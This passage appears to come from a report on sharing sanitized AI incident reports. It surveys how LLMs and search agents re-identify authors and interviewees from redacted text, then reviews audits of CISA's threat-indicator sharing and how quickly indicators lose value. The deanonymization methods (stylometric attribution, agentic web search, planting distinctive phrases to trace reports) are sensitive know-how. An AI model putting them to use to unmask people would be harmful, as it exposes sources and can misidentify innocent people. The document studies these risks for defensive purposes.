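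The organizations involved in an AI incident can differ widely in how many others they could be mistaken for. In the invented booking incident, Northgate and Hillview are two among thousands of dental clinics, while the company that sold them the agent may have only a handful of competitors. A sanitized report could therefore hide the clinics well but leave the vendor easy to identify.

### Recognizing a model by its prose

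Quotations from the AI system are another clue to a report's source. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from five developers' chatbots. It identified the correct chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers, so a reviewer cannot safely assume that paraphrasing a quotation hides its origin.

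Recent models can identify which lab's model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. They showed other models one text at a time, with no list of candidates, and asked which lab's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight labs, the best accuracy was 35%. Models usually mistook the work of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, for Claude's, so an anonymous report that quoted Kimi could be wrongly traced to Anthropic.

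Agent logs contain more code and less prose than these texts, so they may be harder to attribute. But with only eight developers to choose from, even a weak clue can help. If the choice were down to two, a quotation that made one twice as likely as the other could settle it.

A report's wording may also reveal who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference that had never been made public, and it named the reviewer for 55% of them. Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts when it rated the writer as completely unfamiliar. A safety researcher with years of blog posts is therefore at greater risk of being identified from a report in their own words than Dana Ruiz, the clerk at Northgate, would be.

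### What the analyst already knows

k-anonymity depends on guessing which details an analyst can look up, and some analysts know things that no public search would reveal. The US State Department would recognize the visa incident from almost any description, since it received the applications.

An analyst can also create this private knowledge on purpose. *Preserving Both Privacy and Utility in Network Trace Anonymization* (2018) describes an attacker who sends three connections into a network with a chosen combination of times and port numbers. When the operator later publishes its traffic with disguised addresses, the attacker finds those connections and learns which disguised addresses belong to the machines they reached.

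Burkhart and colleagues had recommended truncating addresses as a defense because it merges each machine with its neighbors, much as k-anonymity does. But their later paper, *The role of network trace anonymization under attack* (2010), found that planting traffic on a major network was not difficult and that merging, randomizing or generalizing records did not help much. The attacker can compensate by planting a longer pattern. Someone could try the same with an AI product by using an odd phrase to provoke a failure and looking for that phrase in shared reports.

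Someone who knows a few facts about a person can use them to find that person's written record, even after it has been sanitized. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on patient descriptions from medical exam questions and on conversations with ChatGPT. They gave a search program three reworded facts from an original record, had it find the closest match among the sanitized records, and measured how much of the original a reader could learn from that match. After Microsoft's commercial tool had removed personal details from the patient descriptions, the program still found the right one 79% of the time, compared with 92% for the unaltered text.

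Xin and colleagues report that 74% of the information remained available after this removal. That figure is the share of facts a reader could recover, not the share of patients the program identified. Unsanitized text scored 85% on the same measure. The measure also counts symptoms and test results as leaks, although those are what make a medical record useful. The more worrying result is how easily three facts led to the rest of a record. A former employee who remembers three things about an AI incident might find the company's anonymous report the same way and learn what else went wrong.

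### Searching the web with language models

Identifying the person behind an anonymous text used to take hours of work that few people would do, but Lermen and colleagues have automated it. Their system summarizes a person's writing, extracts clues such as employer, location and interests, searches the web for candidates and checks each one against the clues. They tested it on 338 users of the forum Hacker News after removing their names and links. The system correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had publicly linked their own LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

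Researchers have also identified people who were promised some anonymity. In 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI after redacting identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes how a language model with web search traced six of the 24 interviews tested by matching scientists' accounts of their projects to published papers.

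The rate across the whole collection was much lower. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Many people leave little about themselves online, and nobody outside Anthropic could confirm who the interviewees were, so they generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles. The best models identified 47% to 48% of those people.

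Masking names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li tested this on 143 interviews that at least one of their 12 model setups had already identified. After the masking tool Presidio removed the names, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and 85.3% of the interviews were still identified by at least one setup. The useful clues were mostly in ordinary phrases that are also common in incident reports, such as a job description combined with a project and the years it took.

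Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing average accuracy to 34.2%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. In an incident report, false details could also do more harm than missing ones.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on what the analyst knows. It requires a publisher to add randomness, so that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one record had been missing. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results,

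P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. Here e is about 2.718, and the publisher chooses ε. At an ε of 1, including a record can make a result at most 2.7 times more or less likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

This works well for counts. If the booking agent's vendor publishes its quarterly total of 14 wrong-customer errors, one incident changes the total by only one, so a little noise is enough to hide it. At an ε of 1, the usual method adds or subtracts a random amount that averages one and stays below three 95% of the time, which would hardly affect a regulator's view of trends.

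Hiding a whole company takes more noise than hiding one incident. If eight developers pool their counts and each contributes up to ten incidents, removing one developer could change the total by ten. The noise would then have to average ten, which would make a total of 14 almost meaningless. With hundreds of contributors, the total would be larger and the same noise would matter much less.

A single narrative isn't combined with other records that could mask it. Differential privacy would require the published text to be almost as likely if the incident had never happened. At an ε of 1, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that such an incident had occurred could be at most 73% confident after reading the report. Raising ε lets the text convey more, but weakens the guarantee exponentially.

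Xin and colleagues used a differentially private method to replace the patient descriptions in exam questions, then had a model answer the questions. The model scored 69% with the original descriptions, 44% with no description, and 41% or 42% with the private ones. In one private description, a physical examination found no abnormalities, yet the description went on to list a tender back and a growth on the abdomen.

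### Whether sanitization is futile

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that sanitizing free text either fails to protect people or removes almost everything, because whether a detail is private depends on its context. The results for name masking and differential privacy seem to support this view.

More careful rewriting does much better than either. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a search agent had already traced to particular people or small groups. In its method, a model with web search finds the details that could identify the speaker. Other models then rewrite only the passages that contain those details, produce several versions, and choose one that reveals little while keeping as much useful content as possible.

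| Treatment of the 53 interviews | Still identified, depending on the attacking model | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Name masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| Targeted rewriting | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε of 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε of 140 per word | 4–10 | 59% |

So it is possible to hide the identities of most of these people and keep about three-quarters of what an interview researcher would want. Three-quarters of an incident report may not be enough for an engineer, depending on what is missing, because a single setting can account for half of the report's value. Li and colleagues also warn that stronger models may defeat the method, and a company cannot recall a report it has already published.

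This result is more encouraging for users and customers than for developers. Describing a scientist's field more vaguely can add thousands of people who fit the description, but a report about a leading developer has at most eight candidates, however it is worded.

How much protection a source needs also depends on who reads the report. Removing the company's name is enough for readers who won't investigate further, and it keeps the name out of headlines and search results. But a curious reader can now paste the report into a chatbot, and Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to guess an author. Wen and Li reduced average accuracy to 21.6% by instructing models not to identify anyone, but a person running an open-weight model can leave out that instruction.

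A litigant needs more than a good guess. Even the system that Lermen and colleagues built was wrong about one name in ten, and a company can decline to confirm that a report is its own. A sanitized report that fits two developers may therefore make weak evidence, even if most people in the industry suspect the same one. The law may also protect a source whose identity everybody knows. But suspicion may be enough for a plaintiff to start requesting internal records.

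A determined analyst, such as a competitor or an attacker choosing a target, does not need proof of a report's source, so a developer should expect to lose its anonymity if the report contains enough detail to guide a repair. Coull and colleagues suggest other protections, including legal terms of use, secure servers that researchers can use only remotely, and analysis run by the publisher's own staff. They note that violations of the terms can be hard to detect. Burkhart and colleagues also came to treat anonymization as one part of a system that relies on law and professional norms as well.

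Wrong guesses can also hurt people. When the right name appeared in Wen and Li's search results but the model did not choose it, the model named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Someone could likewise link an incident to the wrong developer, which might then have to disclose details of its own systems to clear its name.

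## What shared cyber threat indicators failed to convey

Organizations that defend computer networks have years of experience with sanitized reports. They mostly exchange threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that others can search for or block. Following a 2015 law, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, a free exchange open to federal agencies, companies, local governments and foreign partners. AIS has distributed millions of indicators, but most participants who spoke to government auditors in its early years said the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them.

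### From submission to release

The inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), which oversees CISA, has audited AIS five times. Its 2022 report, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, explains how an indicator passed through the system. An invented case shows what could happen to an indicator on the way.

A hospital finds malware controlled from a server at 198.51.100.7. Its analyst submits the address, the date and a note: "Reached J. Patel's computer through a fake invoice. Contacts the server twice a day. Block outgoing traffic." The hospital is supposed to remove personal information unrelated to the threat, but the analyst forgets to delete the name. CISA's software flags the note as possibly containing personal information. CISA marks the note "under review" and sends the address and the date to all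 recipients at once, without the hospital's name. Later, a CISA analyst reads the note, deletes "J. Patel's" and releases the rest.

Until that happens, the other participants know only that somebody considers the address bad. They lack the note's details on how the malware arrives, how often an infected computer contacts the server and which traffic to block, even though only the name needed to be removed.

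Other indicators began in classified systems. CISA's analysts removed the classified parts and entered the rest into the unclassified system by hand. The background that explained an indicator could stay classified, so a participant might learn that an address was dangerous without learning whether a foreign intelligence service or a petty criminal was using it.

This process seems to have protected privacy. CISA officials told the auditors in 2020 that there had been no privacy violations in AIS since it began, and they reported none in the later audits either.

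### What the format has room for

AIS sends indicators in Structured Threat Information eXpression (STIX), a format the department developed with the nonprofit MITRE so that security software could read threat reports without human help. An entry consists of labeled fields. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, a 2024 security conference paper by Jin, Kim and colleagues, reproduces a 2014 entry about a server that controlled a family of malware called ET.Evil. The entry gives the server's address, the type of indicator, the malware's name, the organization that produced it, and a rule that makes the detection program Snort raise an alert.

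A company with only the server's address could still block the server or search its old logs for contact with it. If it also had the malware's name, it would know what to look for on any computer that had made contact. The producer's name would help it decide how far to trust the warning, and the detection rule would save it from writing its own.

STIX can also describe attackers, their techniques and recommended defenses, and link them. The format itself allowed participants to share context, although the version AIS used for its first six years supported only some of this context.

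### What participants told the auditors

The evidence about how useful Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) was comes from a small number of people. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) draws on replies from 17 of the 44 participants asked for their views. Eleven said that the indicators lacked the background they needed to choose a response, and six said they had to add information from other sources. Five called AIS effective or helpful. Six of the seven private companies complained about missing context, compared with five of the ten federal agencies.

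The 2022 audit drew on interviews with eight participants, three federal and five non-federal. They generally said the information was not consistently useful and most indicators lacked enough context to act on. Some also complained of false positives. Federal agencies had shared unconfirmed malware indicators, which set off alarms in other participants' security tools. The public collection also included harmless items, which CISA later tried to keep out by improving its list of known good ones. DHS OIG warned that unvetted indicators could lead participants to block legitimate addresses and then trust AIS less.

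The most recent audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), reached the opposite result. The participants who responded said that AIS was useful and effective for protecting their systems, but they were only ten of the 135 organizations that the auditors contacted, and all ten were private. CISA had upgraded AIS in the meantime, which may have helped. But about two-thirds of the participants had also left since 2020, and those that stayed were presumably more likely to value AIS.

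Official ratings of AIS are hard to interpret because the auditors used "adequate" in two ways. In 2022, they checked a sample of indicators and found that CISA had shared them adequately, but a heading in the same audit calls the indicators "not adequate to identify and mitigate threats." IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies, defines sharing as adequate if the indicators are relevant and meaningful and the sharer protects them from unauthorized access. A small company could receive an indicator that meets this standard and still not know what to do.

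Some federal agencies did use threat indicators. The Justice Department fed indicators from AIS into a commercial tool and used it to write many detection rules. The Treasury imported indicators from other agencies into its monitoring system and searched its past records for signs of the same activity. DHS OIG credits shared indicators, including information about malware, with helping CISA and the military analyze the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers compromised widely used network software. In most of these cases, well-staffed security teams used the indicators for detection. Nobody knows how many attacks AIS stopped, because CISA did not design it to record whether anyone used an indicator.

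### Volume and participation

CISA's count of shared indicators rose and fell enormously, but participants could learn little from it about what they were getting. The figures below come from DHS OIG and include a second category, defensive measures, which are ways to detect or block a threat.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
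| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The auditors could not confirm the total for 2020. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to run the count. They also gave the auditors two conflicting diagrams of how data moved through the AIS archive.

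Most participants received indicators without sharing any. Only two of 188 shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018, so the total depended on a few large contributors. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, a news account of the 2024 audit, attributes most of the collapse by 2022 to one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators and stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about transferring its data to AIS.

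The recovery in 2024 also came mainly from one source. A cybersecurity platform that joined that March and passes on its customers' contributions supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. CISA's yearly totals add these two collections to a third, much smaller one, so an indicator that appears in both counts twice. The platform's shares come to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, which suggests that they were largely the same ones. Without the platform's indicators, the public collection would have received about 545,000 in 2024, hardly more than the 514,000 in 2023.

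The number of participants fell for several reasons. According to The Record, CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors and stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation. One major organization discovered the service only through its own research. Federal News Network's *CISA faces challenges to sharing cyber threat information* notes that the same audit also credited CISA with improving AIS. Because participation depended on recruitment and promotion, it is a poor measure of how useful the indicators were. Volume is also a poor measure, because the complaints in the 2022 audit concern the period in which the total nearly tripled.

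### Why the context was missing

In 2022, the auditors blamed AIS's limited functions, a shortage of staff and several external factors. They did not list sanitization as a cause.

AIS offered few fields, and some that could have held context were restricted or optional. A contributor could submit a valid entry that left out much of what a reader would want to know, as with the OECD's form for AI incidents. CISA had expected to fix this by December 2018, but had to wait for a new version of the STIX standard and did not release the upgrade until March 2022. The upgrade added fields for context, a better confidence score, and an "opinion score," which CISA uses to indicate whether other sources support an indicator.

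CISA also had few people to improve the entries. AIS had no dedicated staff in 2017 or 2018. Its manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. AIS then lost two contractor positions in August 2021.

Contributors also left out context on their own. Some federal agencies did not use the labels they had agreed on for an indicator's original source, its last known activity and the threat's characteristics. Smaller organizations could write an ordinary report and email it, but they lacked the staff and tools to convert it into STIX, so the explanations they wrote never reached AIS.

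Sanitization probably made the problem worse in three ways. Declassification could remove the reason an indicator mattered. The privacy review could delay a free-text note that explained what to do. And AIS hid the contributor's identity, which readers could have used to judge how reliable an entry was. The auditors did not estimate how much context was lost each way. But if a contributor submits only an address, CISA has no context to remove, so many entries would have had just as little detail without redaction.

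CISA used a separate service to share classified indicators with companies that had security clearances. It shared 13,163 in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023, then none in 2024, after deciding that the successes did not justify the cost of technology and labor. A representative of one company told the auditors that none of its front-line analysts had a clearance, so the people who would have used the indicators could not see them.

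### The same gaps in public feeds

Public threat feeds allow a rough check of how much of the problem came from sanitization, because their entries do not go through CISA's privacy review. Jin and colleagues built a system called CTI-Lense to collect and assess entries in the STIX format. They identified 84 services connected with STIX, but only ten, not including AIS, published data that anyone could collect for free. The rest were inaccessible, required payment or membership, or used STIX without publishing data. Between October 2014 and April 2023, the ten sources published 10.4 million entries, or 6.4 million excluding duplicates.

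More than 90% of these entries were indicators. Fewer than 5,000 of the 6.4 million described a course of action, the STIX entry type for recommending a response. The indicators nearly always included the trace and a date, but much less often included the information that would help a reader interpret them.

| What the field tells a reader | Indicators that include it, older version of STIX | Indicators that include it, newer version |
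|---|---|---|
| The address, file or other trace | 99.9% | 100% |
| When the producer recorded it | 98.1% | 100% |
| What kind of indicator it is | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| Who produced it | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| How confident the producer was | 34.0% | none |

Only 0.09% of the older indicators came with a detection rule like the one for ET.Evil, and only 1.4% of the newer ones had an expiration date. So the same kinds of context were scarce even where no government reviewer had removed them. Some producers may have cut sensitive details before publishing, but privacy can hardly explain why so few entries include a confidence level.

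Some of the context that seemed to be missing had been recorded in the wrong place. Among the newer indicators that mentioned a method of attack, 98% did so only in the free-text description, where software cannot easily sort or filter it. If AIS contributors did the same, the AIS privacy review would have kept a lot of useful context from recipients, because it held back free text. The software would have been less likely to flag the method if contributors had put it in its own field.

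The information in the fields was not always right, and filling in more of them would not have helped readers much if they could not rely on the contents. Of the entries about attackers, 19% gave the name of a piece of malware or a technique instead of an attacker. Around 60% of malware names matched nothing in three standard reference lists, partly because producers used their own names and partly because of misspellings, such as "Wancry" for the ransomware WannaCry.

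Jin and colleagues also checked 672,985 indicators against VirusTotal, a service that runs files and links through many security programs. At least one program flagged 97% of the web links and 78% of the files, and most of the other files were not in VirusTotal's records. But about half of the internet addresses and 60% of the domain names were not flagged by any program. Some of these were probably dangerous and had escaped notice, and others may have been harmless or no longer in use. A company that received such an address without an explanation could not easily have told which.

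Knowing the producer might have helped. VirusTotal flagged 99.8% of the links from PhishTank, a site that collects reports of fraudulent web pages, compared with 77.7% of the links that named no producer. This difference shows that a source's name can help readers judge how much to trust an entry. It does not show that naming sources makes them more careful, because the comparison depends almost entirely on PhishTank, which specializes in such links. AIS could have kept some of that value by using consistent pseudonyms, which would let readers learn which contributors were reliable without learning who they were.

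### Coverage and speed

Many indicators were never shared, and more context on the others would not have made up for that. The ten public sources together produced an average of 2,063 distinct entries a day, while AV-TEST, a company that tests antivirus software, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. Many of those programs are small variations on one another, and one good rule can catch a whole family. This makes the gap in protection smaller than the gap in numbers, although few of the entries contained a rule.

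The sources also overlapped little. On average, 37.9% of entries within a single source were duplicates, compared with 4.1% across sources. Jin and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that most threat feed data appeared in only one feed. A company that subscribed to a single feed would therefore miss most of what the others reported and could seldom check an unexplained indicator against a second source.

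The feeds listed some types of indicator faster than others. About 72% of web links appeared in the feeds on or before the day VirusTotal first received them, but file fingerprints usually arrived much later. Only two of the ten sources listed the first known sample of WannaCry, one after 96 days and the other after 109. The same two took 55 and 43 days to list the first sample of Mirai, which hijacked large numbers of devices to attack websites.

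Indicators alone can still work when a threat is simple and the response is obvious. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Bouwman and others in which blocklists from public sources stopped COVID-19 phishing more successfully than existing defenses. A list of fraudulent web pages needs little explanation because the only sensible response is to block them. Jin and colleagues also cite a survey by the training organization SANS, which found that for more sophisticated attacks, many organizations value information about techniques, attackers and detection rules more than simple traces.

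### The details that readers needed

The auditors were vague about what they meant by context. Their examples include internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which are themselves indicators. So participants who complained of missing context may have meant different things, including that an entry listed one trace of an attack but not the others. The intelligence agencies' inspector general was more specific, writing in a 2021 report that DHS OIG quotes that much of the information in AIS came without an explanation of why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant.

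A list of suspicious addresses can be worthless without confidence scores, even if half the addresses are dangerous. Suppose a company receives 100 addresses, of which 50 are dangerous. Blocking a dangerous address saves it $1,000 on average, and blocking a harmless one costs it $2,000 in lost business. Blocking all 100 would save $50,000 and cost $100,000, so the company would do better to ignore the list. Suppose instead that each address comes with a confidence score, and that 36 of the 40 addresses with high scores are dangerous. Blocking only those 40 would save $36,000 and cost $8,000, so adding the scores, which identify nobody, would make the list worth $28,000 to the company.

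Participants also needed to know which indicators were relevant to them. CISA officials told the auditors in 2025 that the number of indicators was less of a problem than finding the ones that mattered to a particular industry. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so their owners have to choose, and some organizations avoided collections without categories. An industry label would have helped them. It would also have revealed something about the victim, but the risk of identifying the victim would have been small in an industry with thousands of companies.

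In interviews for the 2017 audit, some representatives said they often could not tell whether CISA wanted them to act on an indicator or just be aware of it. A field marking which of the two was intended would have made this clear without identifying anyone.

These gaps mattered more to some recipients than to others. The department's own security office used AIS indicators only after an outside company had added information to them, and other large organizations could combine AIS with sources they paid for. Smaller agencies told the auditors that they lacked the staff even to sift through what they received.

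## How quickly shared details lose their value

Indicators lose value over time as attackers or systems change, which is called indicator decay. Entries in AIS often included no information about whether the indicator was still relevant. Because of this decay, sanitizing a report can reduce its value even when the reviewer keeps every useful detail, since some details may be released too late to help.

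### What attackers can change cheaply

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), David Bianco ranked the things defenders can detect by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. A security company had just published a long report on a Chinese hacking group. Bianco saw a lot of discussion of the domain names listed in the report, but very little discussion of its data on how the group's 40 or so tools behaved.

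File fingerprints are at the bottom of the pyramid, because changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different fingerprint. Internet addresses come next. A capable attacker can switch them at will, and one who uses an anonymous proxy may do so without noticing. Domain names take slightly more effort to change, since the attacker has to register, pay for and host each one, and a new name may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

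The traces that tools leave, such as an odd phrase in every web request a program sends, are higher up. To remove one, the attacker must work out what gave the program away and fix it. An attacker who loses a whole tool must find or build another and learn to use it. Techniques are at the top. If defenders can detect the theft and reuse of stored login credentials regardless of the program used, the attacker has to learn a new way of working.

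This ranking is a practitioner's judgment about how hard each detail is for an attacker to change. RFC Editor's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a guide in the series that documents internet standards, agrees that addresses and domains are often harder to change than fingerprints. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time*, a security company's blog post from 2025, adds that the pyramid also reflects how hard each detail is for defenders to use. Software can match an address exactly, but a reliable rule for detecting a technique is hard to write. A sanitized report that describes only the technique therefore keeps the information that stays useful longest, but it mainly helps readers with the skill to apply it.

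Durable information can also go stale because people are slow to adopt it. YARA rules describe patterns in malicious files, so one rule can catch many variants of a tool. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) found 8.4 million copies of such rules in 1,853 public collections. Most were duplicates, and people copied rules so long after they were written that the study compares the collections to an archive.

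### A formula for age

MISP is a free platform on which organizations exchange threat indicators. By January 2018, one MISP community had 1,646 users from 845 organizations, too many to know and trust one another personally. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed a score that tells users when to stop relying on an indicator:

score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

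The base is a starting score from 0 to 100 that reflects how far to trust the indicator. The time since someone last saw the indicator in use is t, and τ (tau) is the indicator's lifetime, after which the score is zero. The decay speed, δ (delta), sets the shape of the decline, which is a straight line when δ is 1. With a smaller δ, the score stays high at first and drops steeply near the end. With a larger δ, it drops steeply at first and then levels off.

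Iklody and colleagues work through an example of a malware fingerprint with a base score of 80, a lifetime of 60 days and a δ of 0.3. After 30 days, t/τ is 0.5. Raising that to the power of 1/0.3, or 3.33, gives about 0.10, so the score is 80 × (1 − 0.10), or 72. It falls to 40 around day 49, 20 on day 55 and zero on day 60. If somebody reports seeing the file on day 50, the score returns to 80 and the 60 days start again.

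The other example from Iklody and colleagues contains a mistake. They wanted the score of an address with a seven-day lifetime to halve after two days, and gave δ as 0.55. With that value, the formula leaves about 72 of the original 80 points after two days. Halving the score would take a δ of about 1.8, which is one divided by 0.55. Anyone who copied the published setting would trust a two-day-old address much more than intended.

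The base score depends on context that a reviewer might remove. MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) calculates it from tags that contributors attach. A tag for a completely reliable source is worth 100 and one for a highly convincing phishing message is worth 75, so an indicator with both tags, equally weighted, starts at 87.5. A reviewer who deleted the reliability tag to protect the source would also change the score.

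Fitting the formula to real data is also difficult. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) used 583,783 phishing links and set aside the long-lived ones. About half of the remaining links had expired after three days and 90% after five, so the study set the lifetime at five days. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60% of the links the formula removed had expired, but it removed the rest too early.

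### How long addresses, domains and files last

Addresses lose their value fastest. Netresec cites a 2022 study of hijacked household devices in which 90% of the servers controlling them lasted less than five days. It also cites a study in which servers running Cobalt Strike, a popular attack tool, had a median life of five days.

Domain lifetimes vary much more. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) measured the lifetimes of 5,854 domains from scam text messages that phone users had reported. The median was 118 days, and 65.8% of the domains were still active after 100 days. It also cites earlier work on scam domains with an average of 59.4 days, and another measurement with a median of about half an hour.

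The SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) compared three government-linked hacking groups. It dated domains from historical internet records and files from their first and last submissions to VirusTotal, a file-checking service. It excluded addresses because they changed too quickly to give a meaningful result.

| Group | Domains in sample | Domain lifetime | Files in sample | File lifetime |
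|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT10 (China) | 30 | mean 591 days | 66 | mean 3,140 days |
| APT38 (North Korea) | 30 | mean 403 days | 36 | mean 601 days |
| APT29 (Russia) | 91 | median 40 days | 80 | longer than its domains |

SANS Institute cites the files' long lives as evidence against the pyramid of pain. But APT10's files come from a campaign that ran from 2014 to 2018, so an average life of more than eight years must include many submissions by people examining old files. The figures also don't measure how easily an attacker can replace a file, which was the subject of Bianco's claim.

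An indicator can lose its value in two ways. The attacker can stop using it, so that it catches nothing, or it can come to refer to something innocent, so that it causes false alarms. A fingerprint mostly loses value in the first way, since the file it identifies will always be malicious. An address can lose value in both ways, because the internet provider may assign it to a new customer. CIRCL's *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024), a presentation by the Luxembourg security center behind the MISP platform, therefore recommends short lifetimes for addresses and long ones for fingerprints.

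Knowing who the attacker is also helps a reader decide how long to keep an indicator. The standard MISP formula gave an 18-day-old APT29 domain a score of 64 out of 100. When SANS Institute shortened the formula's lifetime setting from 30 days to about 18 to match that group's habits, the score fell to 3. If a report omits the attacker's identity, as a declassified one might, its readers can only use the general setting.

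Most indicators never match anything. Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied a company with more than 300,000 employees and about 14 million indicators. Only 5,789 of those indicators appeared in the company's traffic over roughly two years. For most types, about 70% of the indicators that appeared did so for the first time soon after creation. First appearances of the other 30% were spread evenly over the whole period, some more than a year after creation.

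How long a company should monitor an indicator therefore depends on the cost of missing a sighting. Tostes and colleagues calculated that if a missed sighting costs less than 2,152 times as much as monitoring one indicator for a day, the company should not monitor any. At 10,000 times, it should monitor each indicator for 248 days, and above 10.5 million times, it should monitor them all permanently. Netresec objects that such calculations leave out false alarms, which become more common as addresses change hands, and recommends keeping an address for only a couple of weeks after its last sighting. The objection seems fair, since the calculation assumes that a day of monitoring costs the same however old the indicator is.

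### Delays before and after publication

Many indicators are already out of date when they are published. In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) searched almost a year of records from government networks for indicators from two leading commercial vendors. They found 248,261 that appeared within 50 days before or after publication. Of these, 81% appeared only before publication and 1.2% only afterward. For the vendor that supplied nearly all of them, activity peaked about 30 days before publication.

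Bouwman and colleagues could not check which matches were real attacks, and government networks probably attract more espionage than theft. Tostes and colleagues had found only 9% of their indicators in traffic from before the indicators' creation dates. The difference between the two studies may reflect how far back each set of logs went.

A late indicator is still of some use to a company that keeps its logs for at least 30 days, because the company can search them and discover a break-in that is already over. The search works best with exact dates. If a reviewer has changed "March 3" to "the first quarter", a company with 30 days of logs cannot tell whether they cover the right day.

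Keeping an indicator secret would not have kept it useful for long either. After publication, the chance of seeing a given indicator on a given day fell by 3.2 percentage points, and the statistical model behind this estimate explained only 8.2% of the variation. Most attackers had apparently moved on for reasons other than publication.

Security companies add delays of their own. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked how information spreads by sending harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors. When run, each program contacted a unique web address that the researchers controlled and left behind a modified copy of itself that carried a record of where it had been. The researchers could therefore see who ran each program, who passed it on and who only looked up its address.

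Two-thirds of the vendors analyzed the programs, almost always within 30 minutes, but only 17% shared what they extracted. Each vendor that produced indicators kept more than half of them to itself. Six vendors passed domain names to central platforms, but only four of those also passed on full web links. The programs themselves circulated less than the domains, even though a recipient could learn much more from a program.

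Companies that did share were often slow. One antivirus company appeared to wait about two days before passing its sample to a central platform, and its submission set off a burst of new analyses. About half of all analyses happened more than three days after submission. Galloway and colleagues estimate that such delays increased the time to block or shut down a domain by up to 20%. Blocking often happened within 24 hours, while shutting down a domain took 8 to 11 days.

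The experiment covered only free services, and paying customers may get faster or fuller information. Galloway and colleagues suggest a commercial motive for some of the delay, since a vendor has exclusive information until it shares it. File fingerprints can take far longer to spread. Jin and colleagues found that 96 days passed before any of their ten public sources listed the first WannaCry sample. A privacy or legal review would add to these delays.

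### The price of a review

A detail's half-life is the time it takes to lose half its value. If the half-life is constant, the share of value left after a review is 0.5^(review time / half-life). With a half-life of two days, a four-day review lasts two half-lives, so a quarter of the value remains.

| Length of review | Value left, half-life of two days | Value left, half-life of one year |
|---|---|---|
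| 1 day | 71% | 99.8% |
| 4 days | 25% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0.003% | 94% |

A two-day half-life is pessimistic for most indicators. If the half-life were five days, matching the median life of the Cobalt Strike servers, 57% of the value would remain after a four-day review and less than 2% after a 30-day review. The one-year half-life for a lesson about how a system fails is an assumption.

When a detail loses its value quickly, sharing a rough redaction immediately can be more useful than waiting for a careful one. Suppose that a quick redaction destroys a quarter of an indicator's value, while a careful one destroys none but takes a day. If the indicator has a half-life of two days, the quick version delivers 75% of the value and the careful version 71%. For a lesson with a half-life of one year, the careful version would still be better even if the review took almost five months.

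AIS followed this logic when it sent out the hospital's address at once and held back the note for review, since the address would expire soon and the note would last longer. But the note explained what to do about the address, so it would have been most useful while the address was still current. Recipients got less value from the two separately than they would have from getting them together.

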